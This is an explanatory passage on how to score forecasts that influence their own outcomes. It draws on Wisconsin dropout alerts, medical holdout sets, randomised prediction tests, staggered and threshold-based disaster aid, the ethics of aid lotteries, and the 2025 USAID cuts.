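A rise of 5 points would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no effect. Two earlier trials, which randomly assigned whole schools to use a warning system or not, found limited benefits. In the larger one, with 73 schools, the warnings slightly reduced chronic absence and course failures after a year, but not suspensions or low grade point averages.

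The design depends on nothing else changing at the line and on nobody being able to move a pupil across it, which is believable for a score that a computer calculates from 40 facts. However, the result only compares a high-risk alert with a moderate one, not with no warning at all. If counsellors have a fixed number of hours, they may have taken time from the moderate group to help the high-risk group, which would widen the gap at the line without adding as many graduates overall.

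### Why ordinary scoring works here

Of 100 pupils with high-risk alerts, about 30 fail to graduate on time and 70 graduate, so a scorer would count 30 hits and 70 false alarms. If the alert raises graduation by 5 percentage points, about 5 of those 70 false alarms are failures it prevented. At the top of the confidence interval, about 12 are. The equivalent figure in the earlier example of 100 aided districts was about 50 of 80.

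The Brier score barely changes either. Without the alert, the risk of not graduating on time would be 35 percent instead of 30. On the recorded outcomes, a forecaster who gives 0.35 would have an expected score of 0.2125, against 0.21 for one who gives 0.30. The difference is the square of the effect, $0.05^2$. An effect of 12 points would add 0.014 to the score, whereas the aid in those 100 districts added 0.25.

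This assumes that the alert had about the same effect on all high-risk pupils as on those near the line. If so, the alert also can't explain the 45-point gap for white pupils with scores of 0.35, who graduated 80 percent of the time, and most of that error came from the model.

Ordinary scoring doesn't show whether the alerts were worth issuing, and it would have worked best if schools had ignored them. More accurate alerts wouldn't necessarily have helped more pupils either. Perdomo and colleagues built one model with all the data and another with only facts about schools and districts. Among the 11 percent of pupils each model ranked most at risk, the graduation rate was 61 percent for the first model and 68 percent for the second. If help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points in either group, both models lead to about 360 extra graduates a year. That assumption is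 reasonable, though the comparison didn't measure effects on pupils far from the cut-off. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that Wisconsin's main difficulty was finding help that works, because it was already easy to tell who needed it.

### Withholding alerts at random

The threshold comparison shows what would have happened without an alert only for pupils at the threshold. If Wisconsin had instead hidden the labels of a random tenth of its pupils, their results would have shown the risk without an alert at every score, including for the pupils most likely to fail.

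Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose this for medicine. One of their examples is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors would treat a random group of women, the holdout set, without a score, and researchers would train the next version on that group alone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that women who got a score but no aspirin are not an adequate substitute. Doctors chose not to treat those women, probably for reasons connected with their risk.

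A holdout set that is too small gives an inaccurate new score, and one that is too large leaves too many women without the benefit of the old one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen size, the total loss from these two effects need not grow faster than $N^{2/3}$ for a population of $N$. With a thousand times as many patients, the total loss is about a hundred times as large, so the loss per patient falls to a tenth. The method therefore works best in large populations and is less suited to famine warnings, because few districts face famine.

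The women in the holdout set still get ordinary care, and some will get aspirin, so their results show the risk without the score, not the risk without treatment. Similarly, an agency that left some districts out of a trigger at random would learn what happens there under ordinary relief. That comparison is the right one for judging whether the trigger is worth having, but it doesn't test a forecast of hunger with no aid. The agency also can't withhold other donors' money, and a published projection reaches all of them.

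### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Ordinary scoring is enough if a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, so it would help to check for an effect first. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that researchers can run before anyone uses a model. The researchers assign each case a "yes" or "no" prediction by coin toss, wait for the outcomes, and check whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. The coin toss matters because a real model predicts "yes" for the riskier cases, so its two groups would have different outcomes even if the predictions had no influence.

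Suppose the outcome occurs at rates $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ in the two groups, and $m$ is the average of the two rates. By their calculation, each group then needs about

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2m(1-m)}{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2}$$

cases, where 3.84 is the value the test statistic must reach to be significant at the 5 percent level. With exactly this many cases the typical result sits right on the line, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Catching it 80 percent of the time takes about twice as many.

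| Rates in the two groups | Cases per group by the formula | Cases per group to detect the effect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.20 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.50 and 0.35 | 84 | 171 |
| 0.75 and 0.70 | 613 | 1,252 |

The last row is about the size of the possible effect in Wisconsin. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available.

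Most of their tests used simulated effects. For a real effect, they used data from a Japanese online fashion shop that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect was so small that they detected it in only about half of the random samples of 100,000 from the men's data.

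Agencies can't issue famine warnings at random, because that would send food to the wrong places and undermine trust in later warnings. The test also works best when predictions shift every outcome in the same direction. If a warning brings aid to some districts and makes traders hoard grain in others, the two effects could cancel out and the test would detect no effect. It also assumes that outcomes are known quickly, but a hunger forecast may take eight months to check.

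### Staggering aid

An agency that can't pay for everyone at once can use the delay to check forecasts. Suppose 40 districts qualify for aid, and there is money for 20 in October and the other 20 in December. The agency draws lots for the order, and surveyors visit all 40 in late November. By then, 20 districts have not received this aid, so scorers can use their outcomes to check a forecast of the risk without it.

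The survey has to come before the second payment, but in the IRC's Nigerian trial it did not. The method also can't test longer forecasts, because by January every district has had aid. Families in the waiting districts who know money is coming may borrow against it, which would make those districts look better off than districts with no prospect of aid.

### From pupils to districts

Aid agencies already use thresholds that would suit a comparison like Wisconsin's. For example, Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme makes emergency payments of 2,700 shillings a month (about $27) when a satellite vegetation index puts an area in severe or extreme drought (Farhat, Merttens and Riungu, 2017, *Evaluation of the Kenya Hunger Safety Net Programme Phase 2*). Researchers could compare areas just inside the severe category with areas just outside it.

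The 20 percent line between Phase 2 and Phase 3 is much less suitable. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* reports that assessments cluster just below it. If analysts round doubtful areas down, some areas recorded at 19 percent are actually worse off than those at 21 percent, and the two sides are no longer comparable. A trigger based on rainfall avoids this problem because analysts can't round down a rain gauge reading.

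Officials sometimes override a trigger or send aid for other reasons. Until 2020, Mexico's disaster fund, Fonden, paid to rebuild roads, clinics and water systems in municipalities where a day's rain reached a set threshold, but some municipalities below the threshold also qualified because of floods or cyclones. In *Saving Lives with Pre-arranged Disaster Aid*, the economist Alejandro del Valle compared municipalities just above the threshold with others just below it. Crossing the threshold made aid more likely but not certain, which researchers call a "fuzzy" design. They estimate the effect of aid by dividing the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the chance of aid.

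Suppose that just above a trigger 80 percent of districts get aid and 30 percent have an emergency, while just below it 30 percent get aid and 50 percent have an emergency. Crossing the trigger raises the chance of aid by 50 points and lowers the chance of an emergency by 20, so aid lowers the risk by $20/50$, or 40 points. If aid has the same effect in every district, the risk without aid is 62 percent, and scorers can check a forecast against that figure. They don't need to know why officials made exceptions, as long as the trigger still affects who gets aid.

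Del Valle estimated that Fonden prevented all the extra deaths in the eight months after a disaster and 75 percent of them over two years. The published version, *Saving Lives with Indexed Disaster Funds* (del Valle, 2024), makes the more cautious claim that the fund can significantly reduce them. Either way, the method can work for disaster aid when a country has enough municipalities and storms.

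Famines are much rarer than school dropouts. Fewer than 1 percent of the Wisconsin pupils were close enough to the high-risk line to count. In *The Economic Impact of the USAID Shutdown*, Nicolini and Sabatini (2026) assembled 2,873 IPC assessments covering areas in 27 African countries from 2017 to early 2026, and the same share of those would be about 25.

Suppose an agency does find ten comparable districts that received no aid, and that half of such districts would have an emergency. The standard error of the rate it observes is

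$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx 0.16.$$

The observed rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, so it could not show whether a forecast of 0.7 was too high.

That calculation assumes the ten districts are independent, but neighbouring districts usually share one drought. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.3, the standard error rises to about 0.30, and ten districts provide less information than three independent ones would. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 independent districts, or 370 districts spread over 37 droughts.

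If aided and unaided districts suffer the same drought, its effect largely cancels out when researchers compare the two groups. A single drought can therefore give a fair estimate of how much aid helped, even though it leaves unclear whether the forecaster usually overstates the risk. But if hungry families walk from unaided districts to neighbouring aided ones, as the IPC's committee expected around Baidoa in 2022, researchers would find more hunger in the aided districts and less in the unaided ones than if everyone had stayed put.

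### Is it right to leave people out?

Most of these methods require some people in danger to go without aid or wait for it. Agencies are supposed to give aid according to need, but a lottery assigns it regardless of need. Hungry people can't freely agree to take part, and a child who dies in a comparison district won't benefit from a better forecast next year. The IRC refused to include a group that received no cash in Nigeria for this kind of reason.

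The main reply is that money is already short. In 2023, funding fell 33 to 53 percent short of what was needed to respond to hunger, according to *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*. If 100 districts qualify and there is money for 60, 40 go without, whether they are chosen by officials or by lottery. The lottery makes the 40 comparable with the 60. Written rules may also be fairer than officials' discretion. *Rules for Recovery* (del Valle, de Janvry and Sadoulet, 2020) found that Fonden's rules protected its money from political abuse.

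This reply justifies a lottery only among districts that officials can't rank by need. If officials know which 40 are worst off, they should fund those first and draw lots among the other 60 for the 20 remaining places. The worst-off districts would then always get aid, so nobody could check the forecasts for them. The reply also doesn't justify holding back money that an agency could spend.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that it can be unethical *not* to have a holdout set, because without one the errors in an outdated or distorted score affect every patient, while a holdout set limits the harm to a few. This is persuasive for a medical score that doctors will use on millions of people, since patients in the holdout set still get ordinary care. It is weaker for famine, because people in the holdout set might get no aid at all and few future forecasts would benefit.

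A lottery loses the least when it is held among districts with forecasts close to the trigger. In the earlier example, aid costs 20 and prevents half of a loss of 100, so the trigger is 0.4, the probability at which aid prevents 20 units of harm on average, equal to its cost. If the agency drew lots among districts with forecasts between 0.35 and 0.45, it would give up at most 2.5 units per district. But that figure subtracts the money saved by not sending aid, and that money goes elsewhere. People in a district that loses the draw still lose about 20 units of protection, and the agency's savings may reasonably not matter to them.

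### The aid cuts as a comparison

In January 2025 the US government cut off aid in many places at once, for reasons unrelated to conditions there. Nicolini and Sabatini used the cutoff to estimate the aid's effect. They compared 388 areas of Africa before and after the stop-work order of 28 January to see whether hunger rose more where USAID had spent more between 2017 and 2020.

The share of people in Phase 4 (Emergency) or worse rose by about one percentage point more in areas that had received a lot of American humanitarian money than in those that had received little. The average share across all the assessments was about 3 percent. The gap was wider in the second half-year after the order than in the first, which would fit agencies using up their stored food. The gap appeared only in areas that were already short of food. When Nicolini and Sabatini repeated the analysis with a false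 date two years earlier, they found no effect. *When aid stops overnight*, a summary from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, estimates the toll by September 2025 at 2.7 million more people in acute food insecurity, 1.6 million of them in Phase 4 or worse.

War makes the result less certain. When Nicolini and Sabatini left out six countries with active conflicts, including Sudan, the estimated effect of losing humanitarian money fell by about four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. Sudan's war began in 2023, so hunger there might have kept rising even if the aid had continued. But the cuts may have made fighting worse, in which case leaving those countries out hides part of the harm. Grist's *Trump gutted USAID. Hunger and violence followed* describes a study in *Science* of 870 African regions, which found that places that had relied heavily on USAID had 12.3 percent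 more conflict after the cuts.

USAID also paid for some of the surveys behind the IPC's assessments. Nicolini and Sabatini found that the IPC had carried out nearly its usual number of assessments, each covering as many areas as before, but they couldn't check whether the underlying data had got worse.

The study used only assessments of current conditions, so it measures the effect of aid and doesn't score any forecasts. The same cuts could test forecasts too. Late in 2024, analysts assumed in their projections that American food would arrive. If they were wrong only about the aid, they should have underestimated hunger mainly in the areas that depended on that food. The exclamation marks that FEWS NET put on its maps in the same months allow a more direct test. Researchers could count how many of the marked areas got worse by a phase after aid stopped. The IPC would have to supply the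 later assessments for the first months, since the same order had shut FEWS NET down.
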